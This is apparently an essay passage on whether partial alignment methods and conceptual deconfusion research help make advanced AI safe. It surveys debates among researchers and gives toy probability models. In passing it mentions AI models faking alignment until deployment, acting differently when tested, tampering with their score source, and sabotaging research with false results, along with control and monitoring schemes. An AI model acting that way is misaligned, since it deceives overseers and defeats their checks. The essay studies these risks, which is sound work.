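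Shlegeris also thinks the methods might work on much more powerful systems, because the concepts that neural networks learn, or the way they organise their computations, could turn out to make them much easier to align. It is hard to base plans on this possibility. Another alignment researcher complains that many proposals contain a step where good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations as if by magic, and asks their designers to remove the step, argue that it is smaller than in rival proposals, or test it. Tests on current models can show how far a method's effects extend today. In a discouraging result from OpenAI's experiments, the influence of midtraining documents faded in less familiar settings.

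Critics of current alignment methods, like their defenders, cannot observe a system's motives directly. In the discussion of *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, a commenter disputed the claim that work on existing methods never gets a system to care about anything and so "isn't real alignment". Yudkowsky had distinguished between getting human preferences into a system's predictions and getting them into its own preferences. The commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts what people want, and what evidence about its inner motivation could settle the question. This is a fair reply to someone who is certain that current methods fail, but it gives no reason to expect that they will scale.

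The case for partial methods is stronger if they can become parts of a better method. Many alignment strategies need transparency tools, and Shlegeris suspects that a brilliant new scheme would still need something like them. But he also says that somebody may later invent an elegant scheme that solves all these smaller problems as special cases, which would leave the earlier work on them wasted. He thinks this happened to a lot of research on computer vision and language processing, which seems "kind of wasted" now that modern deep learning exists.

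His counterexample applies to some kinds of work more than others. Deep learning replaced many of the features that researchers had designed by hand for recognising images, but researchers still used large collections of labelled images to train the new networks and to show that they were better. Wentworth has proposed judging in advance which work will last by asking whether it addresses a bottleneck that many strategies share. Transparency tools pass this test more easily than a refinement to one training method.

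Researchers may learn practical lessons even from a method that later falls out of use. Shlegeris thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback obviously does not solve the whole problem but is a step toward training in which a model helps the human judges. Some evidence suggests that this next step works. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight, which use AI to help people supervise AI, had done better than he expected, although people had put less effort into them than he had hoped. But lessons that help align a later system may also help developers build it sooner.

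Finally, research builds teams and skills. Shlegeris does not know what the decisive research will involve, but he expects it to include machine-learning experiments, arguments about strategy in shared documents, and large groups of people who work well together. He doesn't think people should choose projects only for the practice, because they learn much more when trying to produce something useful. This is his least specific reason, because it applies to almost any project. It also assumes the people who do well at partial methods are the people later work will need, which Wentworth's story of Alice and Bob gives some reason to doubt.

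Shlegeris grants that proposing better approaches might still be a higher priority, but argues that a good outcome requires both good approaches and knowledge of how to make them work. He thought he personally should expand the applied work while his theory-focused colleagues looked for better ideas, partly because he thought it reasonably likely that they would make a lot of progress within a year or two. His division of labour depends on that progress, because if the better ideas never come, the applied researchers will have prepared for a scheme that does not exist.

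### The difference between useful and sufficient

A sympathetic commenter on Shlegeris's draft did not significantly disagree with it but disliked its emphasis. To the commenter, listing reasons to continue looked like "rationalizing not updating" on the evidence that an approach has no hope of working. The commenter asked researchers who could only make small advances to consider making them in people's ability to propose better approaches, instead of improving approaches that everyone knows will not resolve the main issues.

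Shlegeris gives so many reasons that a researcher who loses faith in one can move to the next, as Wentworth accused researchers of doing. But the reasons have different implications. A researcher who believes the work will become an ingredient in later schemes should be able to name those schemes, while one who believes the method might happen to scale should be testing it on larger models. Committing to one reason before starting would make it much harder to rationalise a failure.

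Shlegeris has a similar worry. He says that people who study these techniques often blur two claims. The first is that the research is useful and will plausibly help a lot. The second is that the technique might align weakly intelligent systems but may have flaws that appear only in powerful ones, and that these flaws may be impossible to observe in advance. Both claims can be true, so useful work can still be insufficient. He suspects that much of the blurring reflects disagreement, since many of these people do not believe the second claim.

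In 2023 he posted *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, a talk describing his favourite plan for aligning very powerful AI, and added that his attitude to the plan's risks now seemed "way too blasé". He put the chance of an AI takeover at something like 10–20% if companies followed that kind of plan and deployed such systems within ten years. He had realised this mostly by talking to Greenblatt and to Beth Barnes, who was developing safety standards for AI companies. Plans like his probably could not meet the standards she wanted.

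He attributed the mistake to how he saw his job, which was to help developers make the best of whatever situation they were in. He saw keeping them out of situations that put the techniques under great strain as somebody else's job, so he often did not have in mind that the situation was unacceptable. This is a sensible way to divide up work, but it can lead even a careful researcher to forget that a useful technique may not be sufficient.

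One commenter preferred limited problems for a more personal reason. They found it unbearable to think seriously about choosing the goals that would shape the whole universe, but they could think about how to make language models honest and possibly help with that. A researcher who can't bear to think about the full problem is unlikely to solve it and may do good work on a smaller one, though Wentworth would probably call this preference a flinch.

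### Ngo and Shah on engineering and science

The most detailed recent argument about partial methods began with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), in which Neel Nanda announced that his mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind had moved away from its ambitious aim of reverse-engineering neural networks. The team would now choose problems that suited its skills and lay directly on the path to AGI going well, and it would measure progress on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for the real goal. Nanda wanted more researchers to do the same. In a talk the day after he published, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he made the same case for testing ideas against safety problems in today's models.

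Richard Ngo replied that this sort of reasoning steers people away from important science. He was sceptical of theories of change, of comparative advantage, and of asking whether work will be useful within ten years. He thought that open-ended curiosity often drives breakthroughs and that the most important ones are nearly impossible to justify beforehand. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting, before they had invented their theories, how those theories would change the world.

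Ngo thought the rest of the field had become "marginalist". He quoted Shlegeris, who said he mostly thought about fairly cheap measures that AI companies could adopt on a low safety budget, and about how to get the companies to raise that budget slightly. To Ngo, everyone seemed to have given up. He thought MIRI and Christiano had at least known what progress on understanding intelligence would feel like, and he feared that the next generation would abandon this goal without ever learning what it was.

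Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, objected that some people simply think marginal approaches can reduce risk substantially. He listed several that he thought could make the difference between a catastrophe and none:

- reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer (chain-of-thought monitoring)
- limiting the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm (AI control)
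- using AI to help people check the work of AI (amplified oversight)
- a training method called MONA, which discourages plans that people cannot follow
- interpretability for models that reason at length.

Any of these might solve the problem, Shah said, though perhaps without anyone knowing in advance that it had.

Ngo withdrew the word "marginalist" and instead sorted the work by its aim. Political work no longer tries to make models more aligned and mainly aims at political outcomes, such as persuading politicians or company leaders. Engineering-type work tries to make models more aligned by practical means. Science-type work might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and if it succeeds, people will know in advance that it works. Ngo said he hadn't cared about knowing in advance before but now did. His complaint about giving up was aimed at political work, while nearly everything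 on Shah's list was engineering. He thought most of those methods could have a scientific version, but that people were mostly doing the engineering one. He classed pragmatic interpretability as nominally engineering, but at risk of becoming political. For instance, research that stops models from behaving differently when tested could help fix them, or it could end up mainly producing better evidence to show politicians.

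Shah answered that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from engineering-type work, so anyone who thinks such work could succeed should lean toward it. He added that "engineering" here covers a great deal of what most people call science, including much academic research. Ngo accepted this point about the word. But the breadth of the category weakens Shah's argument, because if engineering includes most ordinary science, its share of past progress is weak evidence about whether alignment needs one of the rare exceptions.

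Ngo claimed that researchers have to be trying to do something principled for their contribution to be "robustly positive". He thought only mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations (the mathematical study of how agents reason) met this condition. He could not tell whether human-feedback training, evaluations and almost all governance work were good, bad or roughly neutral. He also denied believing that everyone would die unless people understood intelligence from first principles. In his view, less principled work might still reduce the risk, but only by luck, and trying to get lucky can do harm.

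Shah agreed that the work could turn out to be harmful, as nearly any action could, including donating money for malaria nets. He still expected the work to reduce risk substantially overall. He thought Ngo was either treating unclear effects as worth nothing on average or refusing to take actions that might backfire. In the second case, he thought they disagreed about how to make decisions under uncertainty.

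Ngo and Shah narrowed their dispute without settling it. Ngo conceded that "given up" should have been something like "given up on tackling the most fundamental aspects of the problem", and said each had mistaken the other for someone more extreme. He guessed they would both agree that no single marginal approach makes reliable progress, but he was more willing than Shah to say that a large group of people pursuing such approaches would not reliably improve things. Shah replied that he would give any part of the field, including the scientific part, at least a 10% chance of making things worse, although he thought science was less likely to. He said nobody's work was reliable by that standard, so he still did not understand Ngo's position. He was also surprised that Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50%, since ordinary improvements should matter most when the outcome could go either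 way.

Shah has the stronger argument about reliability. If the field accepted only work with no real chance of backfiring, it would also have to give up interpretability, since Soares fears that developers will use its results to build more capable systems. Ngo is right that the effects are hard to judge, and the unresolved dispute over WebGPT shows that they can remain so for years. This is a reason to examine particular projects for harm, and it is a stronger objection to human-feedback training than to, for example, a monitor that only reads a model's reasoning.

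### Engineers, evaluators and tool builders

If engineering-type research counts, so does much of the work that makes it possible. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst of AI risk, thinks the vast majority of the technical work still needed to prevent an AI takeover is empirical, measured both by hours of work and by the credit it should get. Experiments at that scale need people to build training environments, write tests and keep the software running. Even a defender of mathematical alignment research, who considers it neglected and perhaps crucial, concedes that theory will produce results only by engaging with "pretty mundane, prosaic things".

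Research on "model organisms" shows how this dependence works. Biologists use the term for fruit flies and other species that are easy to study. In alignment, it means real models placed in simplified environments built for studying misalignment. Researchers ask whether they can get a model to misbehave, how hard that is, and how well a proposed remedy works when they can measure success. According to Transformer, many early demonstrations of misalignment came from this research. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, values it as a place to try something, see it fail and improve it. People who propose alignment methods could not measure their results without these environments, even though the researchers who build them may never propose a method themselves.

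*Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) argued for this kind of work when there was much less of it. The essay proposes deliberately creating deception in existing models, along with other failures theorists had described, such as a trained system developing its own objective. Researchers could then measure these failures safely and look for a theory that would extend to larger models and eventually to AGI. The essay accepts the theorists' view that only a general theory can assure people in advance that a method will scale, and adds that theory needs a huge base of evidence.

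A better-documented case of a tool leading directly to a result comes from outside alignment. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes how Zeiler and Fergus developed a new attribution method in 2013, which traces a network's output to the parts of the image that produced it. They used it to find a classifier that was then the best on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. Later, the discovery of "induction heads", parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in a text, led other researchers to better designs for a different kind of model.

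In both cases the tool or discovery made AI more capable. This is good evidence that understanding a network can help people improve it, but a tool helps its users with whatever they are doing. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* makes a related complaint about pragmatic interpretability, Nanda's new programme. Ambitious interpretability might one day guarantee that a model was reporting its beliefs honestly, which could change the whole situation. The author cannot see how pragmatic interpretability would have such a large effect and asks whether it is "just a force multiplier" for existing strategies.

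Helping others carry out existing strategies is a reasonable way to contribute if those strategies are good. Most of the uncertainty about the research therefore also applies to the work that supports it, and an engineer who doubts a method should also doubt the value of speeding it up. Tools that serve many methods are a safer choice. A tool builder can also get evidence that a theorist usually can't, by finding out who uses the tool and whether they could have got their results without it. Anthropic released Petri to other researchers, which makes that kind of check possible.

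### The claim that current methods may be enough

Shlegeris defended partial methods while assuming that they would eventually fail, an assumption some researchers now doubt. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at Redwood Research and at FAR.AI, another safety organisation, quit his job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current strategies will be enough. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. Transformer reported both changes of mind in early 2026, before that summer's incidents in which AI agents attacked real organisations during tests.

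One of their reasons is that language models learn about human values before anyone tries to align them. In 2019 prominent researchers still argued about whether AI could ever understand what people value. The leading systems then learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, which would teach it nothing about honesty. Today's models first learn from vast amounts of human writing, and Garriga-Alonso says they come out understanding human values "fairly innately". Anthropic relies on this when it gives its model Claude a written constitution, because a model has to know what "harmless" means before it can follow a principle about it. But a model can understand a value without acting on it, which was Yudkowsky's point about predictions and preferences.

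The more important reason is that developers can make mistakes and learn from them, which directly contradicts Yudkowsky's claim that the first dangerous failure would be fatal. Garriga-Alonso thinks no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models cost so much, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far arrived in a smooth progression. Supporters of this view also respond to the fear that a system will pretend to be aligned until it is deployed. They say that most mathematically possible agents with long-term goals might do so, but training does not pick one at random. They add that if a model does adopt a misaligned character learned from human writing, it will probably misbehave in ways that people can check, since nothing in that writing was superintelligent.

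Wentworth's older objection to relying on iteration is that it helps only when people understand their goal well enough, since a developer who can't recognise a bad result will not learn from it. Leading alignment researchers raised a similar concern in response to the new optimism. Leike said that alignment was still "on easy mode" because models were not yet truly superhuman. Hubinger thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people, which nobody had yet tested in practice. Greenblatt thinks well of scalable oversight but expects many things to start breaking down once models are qualitatively far beyond human ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects trouble around the point where systems become more powerful than people, because they will then have many more ways to act, including ways to hide what they are doing. He has put the chance of things going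 "really, really badly" at 25%.

Both sides can accept the same record of progress because they disagree about systems that did not exist when they made these claims. The optimists' answer to the worry about oversight is to have weaker but trusted models monitor stronger ones. Dalrymple is hopeful about this, partly because current models are more aligned than he had expected. This monitoring would have to keep working each time the gap in capability widened, and experience with models that people can still check is weak evidence that it will.

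If the optimists are right, partial methods have already done much of the job, but researchers have less reason to continue this work, which is why Garriga-Alonso left. Dalrymple's estimate does not support going that far, since a 5% chance of extinction would still make AI one of the largest dangers people face. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to reach the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors. Greenblatt believes the risk depends a great deal on how hard people try, and that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could lower the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. If so, a method that is good enough in theory still needs people to test it, build it into real systems and persuade companies to pay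 for it.

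## The view that conceptual work counts before there is a proposal

Many conceptual researchers don't produce working software, as researchers who build monitors or auditing tools do. They may spend years on what it means for a system to have a goal, and end with a definition that no developer will ever put into a product. They argue that people have to be able to state a problem before they can judge solutions to it. If so, some of the work has to come before any full alignment proposal, and it can count as a contribution while no proposal exists.

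### What chess programmers needed first

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly concluded that a person was hidden inside, but part of his argument was that no machine could play chess. Poe argued that each step in Charles Babbage's calculating machine followed necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position, and even if one did, the opponent's reply would not.

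In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess perfectly. It would list every legal move, and every reply to each move, until every line of play ended in a win, a loss or a draw. Then it would work backwards from those results, giving each position the value of the best next position for White if it is White's turn, or the worst for White if it is Black's. This removes Poe's difficulty, because the machine doesn't have to know which reply the opponent will choose, only what each reply would be worth.

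Nobody can run this program, since there are too many possible games. Practical programs look some moves ahead and then estimate, for example by counting the pieces each side has left. After Shannon, designers knew they were estimating the value that the full search would give. They could ask when piece-counting would go wrong, such as halfway through an exchange, and make the program search further there. Before Shannon, someone might have noticed that a rule of thumb tended to win, but would have had no standard to compare it with.

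Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, use this history to justify MIRI's research. They argue that testing alone can't justify trust in a very capable system, because the system may find strategies its designers never imagined. People also need to know exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and why it should solve it. Nobody can explain why a system works before it exists, but researchers can start defining the problem now.

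Another MIRI post, *MIRI’s Approach*, suggests checking for this kind of confusion by asking whether you could write the program if you had a computer the size of Jupiter. If the task comes with a score, the answer is roughly yes. The program treats every computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about where the score comes from. It discards those that conflict with what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the actions that the remaining hypotheses predict will score highest. It never looks inside a hypothesis, so if it can tamper with whatever produces the score, it probably will.

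Soares's diamond example has no such score. The program would have to find the carbon atoms inside its own model of the world, and keep finding them after it learned that atoms consist of smaller particles. According to the post, nobody knows how to write this program even with unlimited computing power, which suggests that a basic concept is missing.

Chess is a convenient example, though, because Shannon started with exact rules and an agreed meaning of winning, and alignment has neither. His impossible program also resembled the practical ones, but this isn't true for every problem. Sorting a list by trying every order until one is right, for example, teaches almost nothing about sorting quickly. A reader of *MIRI's Approach* suggested that unlimited computing power might make the problem harder, because a system that modelled the distant future in detail would need values covering an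 exponentially growing range of outcomes.

Soares and Fallenstein concede that application has often come before theory. They claim only that certain theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people. The example of chess can't support that claim, because a bad chess program harms nobody and its designers can try again.

### What MIRI means by deconfusion

MIRI's fullest explanation of deconfusion is *2018 update our new research directions* (Nate, 2018), which several of its staff wrote and Nate Soares endorsed. It defines deconfusion roughly as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense." As an example, Soares describes wondering at ten how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty, Soares no longer was,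 although he was a worse mathematician than they were, because others had since worked out better concepts that he could learn. MIRI hoped to develop concepts that future AGI developers could use in the same way, without repeating its work.

The update also gives an example from alignment. Some dangers seem to arise only once a system is reasoning about the real world. The chess computer Deep Blue reasoned only about a chessboard, so nobody had to worry about it seizing power, however fast it ran. But it is hard to say what counts as reasoning about the real world. It can't require an accurate picture of the universe, because ancient hunter-gatherers who believed in forest spirits were certainly doing it. A developer who wanted to keep a system from reasoning about the real world would first need someone to work out what that means.

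Logical induction is one of MIRI's main results. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it has no good way to represent being 70% sure of an unproved mathematical claim. Logical induction gave people a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to such claims in principle, which nobody had been able to write down a few years before the update. Soares said that machine-learning researchers were not using the theory and that it was not meant for them to use. He was excited because it left him and his colleagues a little less confused.

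### Bensinger's defence

Bensinger's case for this research starts from puzzles about self-reference and counterfactuals that interrupted MIRI's sketch of an aligned AGI. He argues that confusion about such basic matters is a sign that designers can't search efficiently for good approaches. Clearing it up should therefore help them, even if the results never appear in the finished design.

Bensinger's *Comment on decision theory* quotes Soares's statement of the puzzle about counterfactuals. Let f be a function that takes an AI system's next action and returns a number for how good the world would be if the system took it. Choosing well means finding an action that makes f large. But the system will take only one action, so evaluating f for the others requires working out what would have happened if it had taken them. If the system is a program running inside the world that f describes, its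 code may already determine what it will do. Supposing that it does something else then means supposing something false about the code, and there is more than one way to decide what else would be different.

The Jupiter-sized program treats the world as separate from itself, so it has trouble with self-reference. A system that is part of the world should consider only worlds that contain it, and Soares and Fallenstein list defining the set of such worlds as an open problem.

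Developers may not all need to solve these puzzles to build an aligned system. MIRI ran into them because it tried to write the reasoning down. A developer who trains a neural network never defines f, and the network learns some way of handling "what if" questions, as people do. Bensinger grants that evolution, which has no understanding of probability theory, produced human beings. So the puzzles matter much less to developers who only need a system to reason well than to those who need to understand how it reasons.

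The claim about searching efficiently is meant to show that developers do need this understanding. In the discussion under adamShimi's post, Bensinger compared them to someone who isn't sure whether chess is computable and is therefore badly placed to look for good chess programs. He wrote elsewhere that without the basics they would be "flying blind", unable to say in advance which kinds of design were promising or to trace a fault to its cause. Deep learning is an obvious counterexample for capability, because developers have made a great deal of progress by trial and error. It is a weaker counterexample for safety, because trial and error depends on people being able to see the errors and survive them. This step in the argument is therefore only as strong as the case for expecting hidden or irreversible failures.

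If confusion about counterfactuals is only a sign that designers understand too little, solving that puzzle could leave them searching as badly as before. Bensinger's argument therefore depends on the solution also helping with other problems. He thinks it might become easier to work out what a system is thinking about, ensure that it uses no computing power on unintended problems, and limit how much thought it gives to a task.

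Probability theory is the best precedent. Nobody builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner, but *MIRI's Approach* points out that a researcher who knows the theory can find things a system can never learn by looking for possibilities to which it gives a starting probability of zero. The theory can thus expose a fault in a system that doesn't implement it. Bensinger offers no comparable example for decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. His conclusion is plausible, but it rests mostly on the analogy with probability theory.

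### Four arguments that people confuse

Supporters and critics of MIRI's agenda have often argued about different claims. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four such claims.

| Argument | What the research would provide | A supporter | Main reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some understanding that helps with safety | Wei Dai | It may also help people build more capable AI |
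| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without a precise theory | MIRI staff | Other research also reduces confusion, and imprecise theories may be too remote from real systems |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build a safe AGI from the ground up | Abram Demski, who thinks such a theory is possible | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the theory too costly to apply |
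| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict how any AI system will act | John Wentworth | The same replies |

Rice and Manheim use logical notation to distinguish precise specification from prediction. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict AI system x well enough. Precise specification requires ∃x P(x), meaning that this is true of at least one system, while prediction requires ∀x P(x), meaning that it is true of every system. The difference matters because developers may reach AGI by training networks whose reasoning nobody designed. A theory of one well-understood system would then help only if people could build that system and chose to use it instead.

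In this classification, supporters of every argument except incidental utility also hold that alignment is impossible without the research. Bensinger claimed less, saying only that less confusion "might" make good approaches easier to find. A researcher who only wants to know whether the work contributes can rely on incidental utility, which is a weaker claim still. Dai, for example, thinks decision theory helps people understand how an AI system that makes decisions in a flawed way might fail. But he stopped working on it, partly because he feared it would advance AI capabilities, so even someone who relies on this argument needs some reason to think the benefit outweighs the harm.

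### Shimi on why both kinds of research are needed

Shimi argues that alignment is what game theory calls a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same reward. If only the conceptual researchers succeed, people will understand well in the abstract what to do but be unable to put it into practice in time. If only the applied researchers succeed, people will be very good at building and examining models but have no principled idea of what to watch for. Everyone loses in both cases, so he thinks it makes no sense to call one kind of research more important.

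Shimi's argument is a good answer to contempt between the two groups, but a poor guide to what a particular person should do next, because two things can both be necessary when one is much scarcer. As a rough model, suppose the chance of success is proportional to C × A, where C is the amount of conceptual progress and A the amount of applied progress. An extra unit of C then adds an amount proportional to A, so conceptual work is worth more when applied work is plentiful. Since Shimi thinks there has been far more applied research than conceptual research, he could have drawn a stronger conclusion than he did. The model assumes that conceptual progress is necessary, which people who expect current methods to be enough would dispute.

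Shimi also thought some kinds of conceptual research were more promising than others. He doubted that MIRI would have time to finish its mathematical programme, and thought people would need to know how to align neural networks if AGI came from them. Bensinger replied that it looked "super doomed" to him either to align AGI built by current methods or to write down a perfectly aligned AGI from scratch. He said he preferred research that attempted neither.

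In *traps of formalization in deconfusion*, Shimi warns that researchers can mistake formalisation for deconfusion. He trained in theoretical computer science, where a proof remains valid, whereas an informal argument about alignment can seem convincing one day and fail the next, when a colleague questions what a word means. This makes it tempting to write down a mathematical definition quickly and study that instead, without checking that it fits the original idea. He had done this himself with goal-directedness (acting as if in pursuit of a goal) until Wentworth pointed out the problem. He had also written a post arguing that he didn't need to look at how people would apply the concept, but later decided that he was wrong.

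Researchers can also judge a definition by the standards of mathematics, valuing elegance, generality or technical sophistication over accuracy. Shimi thinks most deconfusion needs only fairly basic tools, such as graphs and probability distributions. Wentworth advises working out a concept for one use at a time and then unifying the results. He rarely expects a good definition from fewer than three uses, and he picks uses that differ as much as possible. Shimi adds that philosophers and social scientists probably need the opposite warning, because they tend to formalise too little.

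### Objections to conceptual work

Critics often complain that the work is too slow. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) calls one statement of MIRI's agenda highly speculative because it depends on breakthroughs in long-standing puzzles about self-reference and the relation between mind and world. Bensinger said that shorter expected timelines were the biggest reason MIRI began to diversify. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reports that MIRI later moved away from agent foundations because it was "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results in time.

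Supporters can reply that a partial gain in clarity is useful without a finished theory. That is true of a distinction that an experimenter could use next month, but not of a programme whose benefits arrive only at the end. Soares also believes that some confusions can't be resolved until others have been, so adding people later won't make up for a late start. This was a good reason to begin in 2014, and it makes such a programme less attractive to someone beginning now. Researchers might hope to leave the remaining work to AI systems, but Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems partly because they thought delegating them would be unsafe.

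Lack of feedback is a more serious problem, in part because it makes slow progress hard to tell from none. MIRI admitted in its 2018 update that the evidence for its progress was mostly abstract arguments, with only weak practical demonstrations. It also announced that it would keep most new results private by default, and expected to lose useful criticism as a result. Mathematicians do get feedback from proofs, but a proof shows only that a theorem follows from the definitions, not that a definition of "goal" describes what people are worried about.

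Soares's best answer is that conceptual work sometimes lets people do something they couldn't do before, such as write down any theory at all of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims. He also notes that a successful clarification is hard to get credit for because it tends to sound obvious once somebody states it, though claims that never needed clarifying sound obvious too.

Critics also object that the theories describe idealised agents, while developers build trained networks. Rice and Manheim report that Daniel Dewey, then a programme officer at the funder Open Philanthropy, had doubts of this kind. He pointed to AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent, as work very close to MIRI's that did not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. Christiano suspected that the details of good reasoning were messy. Bensinger answers that MIRI never wanted AI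 systems to run on decision theory. A rocket does not contain the law of gravity either, but engineers can use the law to calculate where the rocket will go. To answer Dewey, somebody would have to use one of these theories to make a surprising prediction about a trained network, and then confirm it.

Finally, philosophers could defend almost any of their work in the same way. A scholar of free will or the nature of meaning could say that AI developers are confused about these subjects and would design better systems if they were not. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said that she would find most of the institute's efforts "inane" without the concept of deconfusion, so the concept has to justify a lot of work. MIRI narrows the field by looking for problems that would remain even if the task were much simpler, that people can work on now, that ordinary AI research won't solve and that nobody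 could safely leave to a machine. These criteria rule out a lot, but someone who wanted to study free will could probably argue that it meets them.

### How to tell whether conceptual work serves alignment

It helps to ask who is waiting for the answer. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give a clear example. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. Developers would train the agent through debate to be honest and continue training it after deployment. The argument depends on four claims:

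- the agent has become good at the debate game
- being good at the game means that it is mostly honest
- it will not become much less honest during deployment
- the setting can tolerate some errors.

Developers can measure whether the agent wins debates. Connecting winning to honesty takes conceptual work, because somebody has to define honesty in this setting and explain why dishonest arguments should lose. If a theorist found a way for a dishonest debater to win reliably, the developers would have to change the training or stop arguing that winning is evidence of honesty.

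This suggests a practical test of whether conceptual work serves alignment, which is whether the researcher can name someone who designs, trains, tests or deploys AI systems and say what that person would do differently if the research gave one answer rather than the opposite one. Following Wentworth's advice, the researcher should also have tried the concept on several different kinds of case, including at least one trained model.

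The link between winning and honesty passes the test. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree over whether an agent should consider only what its choice would cause or also what the choice would be evidence for. This dispute fails the test as philosophers usually conduct it. It would pass if someone showed that the answer affects whether a model will report misconduct by another copy of itself, since developers could then decide whether to let copies monitor each other. Logical induction does less well than its mathematical interest would suggest, because MIRI said it didn't expect anyone training models to use it.

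Soares would probably say that this test comes too early, since he thinks researchers are still too confused to name the problem precisely. The test could allow for this by letting the person who is waiting be another theorist, as long as the chain eventually reaches somebody who works on actual systems. Rice and Manheim point out that a theory of change becomes weaker with each assumption it needs, and every extra theorist in the chain adds at least one. A researcher whose work is several steps away should therefore write the steps down and ask the next person whether they would use the result.

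## Whether the problem comes in parts that add up

Two researchers can agree about how well a monitoring tool works and still disagree about whether it helps, because its value depends on what else has to go right. The tool may be worth a great deal if good engineering could be enough to make a system safe, but it is worth little if safety also requires a conceptual breakthrough that nobody makes. Much of the disagreement between people like Soares and people like Shah is of this kind.

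### When success requires both parts, and when one is enough

Suppose that alignment depends on a conceptual advance, which has a chance c of arriving in time, and an engineering advance, which has a chance e, and that neither affects the other. This example uses the invented values c = 0.2 and e = 0.5.

If success requires both advances, its chance is c × e, which is 0.10 when c is 0.2 and e is 0.5. A project that raises e to 0.6 brings the total to 0.12, while one that raises c to 0.3 brings it to 0.15.

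If either advance is enough, alignment fails only if neither arrives. The chance of success is then 1 − (1 − c)(1 − e), which is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.60. The engineering project now raises that chance to 0.68, and the conceptual project raises it to 0.65.

| | Success requires both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Gain from adding 0.1 to engineering | 0.02 | 0.08 |
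| Gain from adding 0.1 to the concept | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The engineering project is worth four times as much in the right-hand column. When success requires both the concept and the engineering, better engineering matters only if the concept arrives, which happens 20% of the time. When either is enough, better engineering matters only if the concept doesn't arrive, which happens 80% of the time. The conceptual project is worth the same in both columns only because e is one half.

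If success requires both and c is zero, engineering doesn't help, however good it is. Soares sees most of the field in roughly this way, since he calls the hard part necessary and thinks almost nobody is working on it. Shah, who thinks any of several practical methods might prevent a catastrophe, is closer to the right-hand column. Shlegeris agrees with Soares that success requires both, but he expected his theoretical colleagues to make progress. He and Soares could accept the same column and still disagree about the value of engineering, because they put different numbers on c. Soares doesn't claim that c is exactly zero, which would be a much stronger claim than saying it is very small.

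A researcher may not know which column is right. If q is the probability that success requires both, the engineering project gains 0.08 − 0.06q on average, while the conceptual project gains 0.05 for any q. The two projects are equally good when q is 0.5. So researchers who disagree a lot about q might only disagree about which of two useful projects is better.

People also have different skills. Someone who could add 0.1 to engineering might be able to add only 0.03 to the concept with the same effort. That person would contribute more by staying in engineering even if success certainly requires both, because the gains are then 0.02 from engineering and 0.015 from the concept. A strong theorist with the same beliefs about alignment would reach the opposite conclusion.

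The example assumes that the two advances are independent, which probably understates the value of engineering, because experiments can show theorists which ideas are wrong. If the engineering project also raised c by 0.02, its gain would rise from 0.02 to 0.032 when success requires both advances.

It also assumes that the chances rise smoothly as people do more work. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (2023), Nicolas Côté and Bastian Steuwer argue that the usual methods of assessing charities make a similar assumption, that benefits vary continuously with the scale of the work, and that this is false in a wide class of cases. Alignment theory may be one of them, since nine-tenths of a proof may be no use to anyone. If an advance takes ten people and only nine join, all nine have wasted their time. But a person deciding whether to join doesn't usually know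 how many others will, so there is still some chance that joining will complete the group. That chance is good if about ten people seem likely to join and very poor if two do.

### The success curve

In his exchange with Ngo, Shah used a different model, the logistic success curve, which is an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the total quality of everyone's efforts. The curve is nearly flat where success is almost impossible or almost assured, and steep in between. Shah thinks complex situations usually follow such a curve, and that anyone in the middle of it should be able to find many things that help, including ordinary engineering.

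The curve becomes a straight line if we measure success in log-odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. Log-odds are 0 at 50% and about −4.6 at 1%. Work that adds 0.1 to the log-odds raises a 50% chance of success to 52.5%, but a 1% chance to only 1.1%. The same work therefore adds about 25 times as many percentage points in the middle of the curve as near the bottom.

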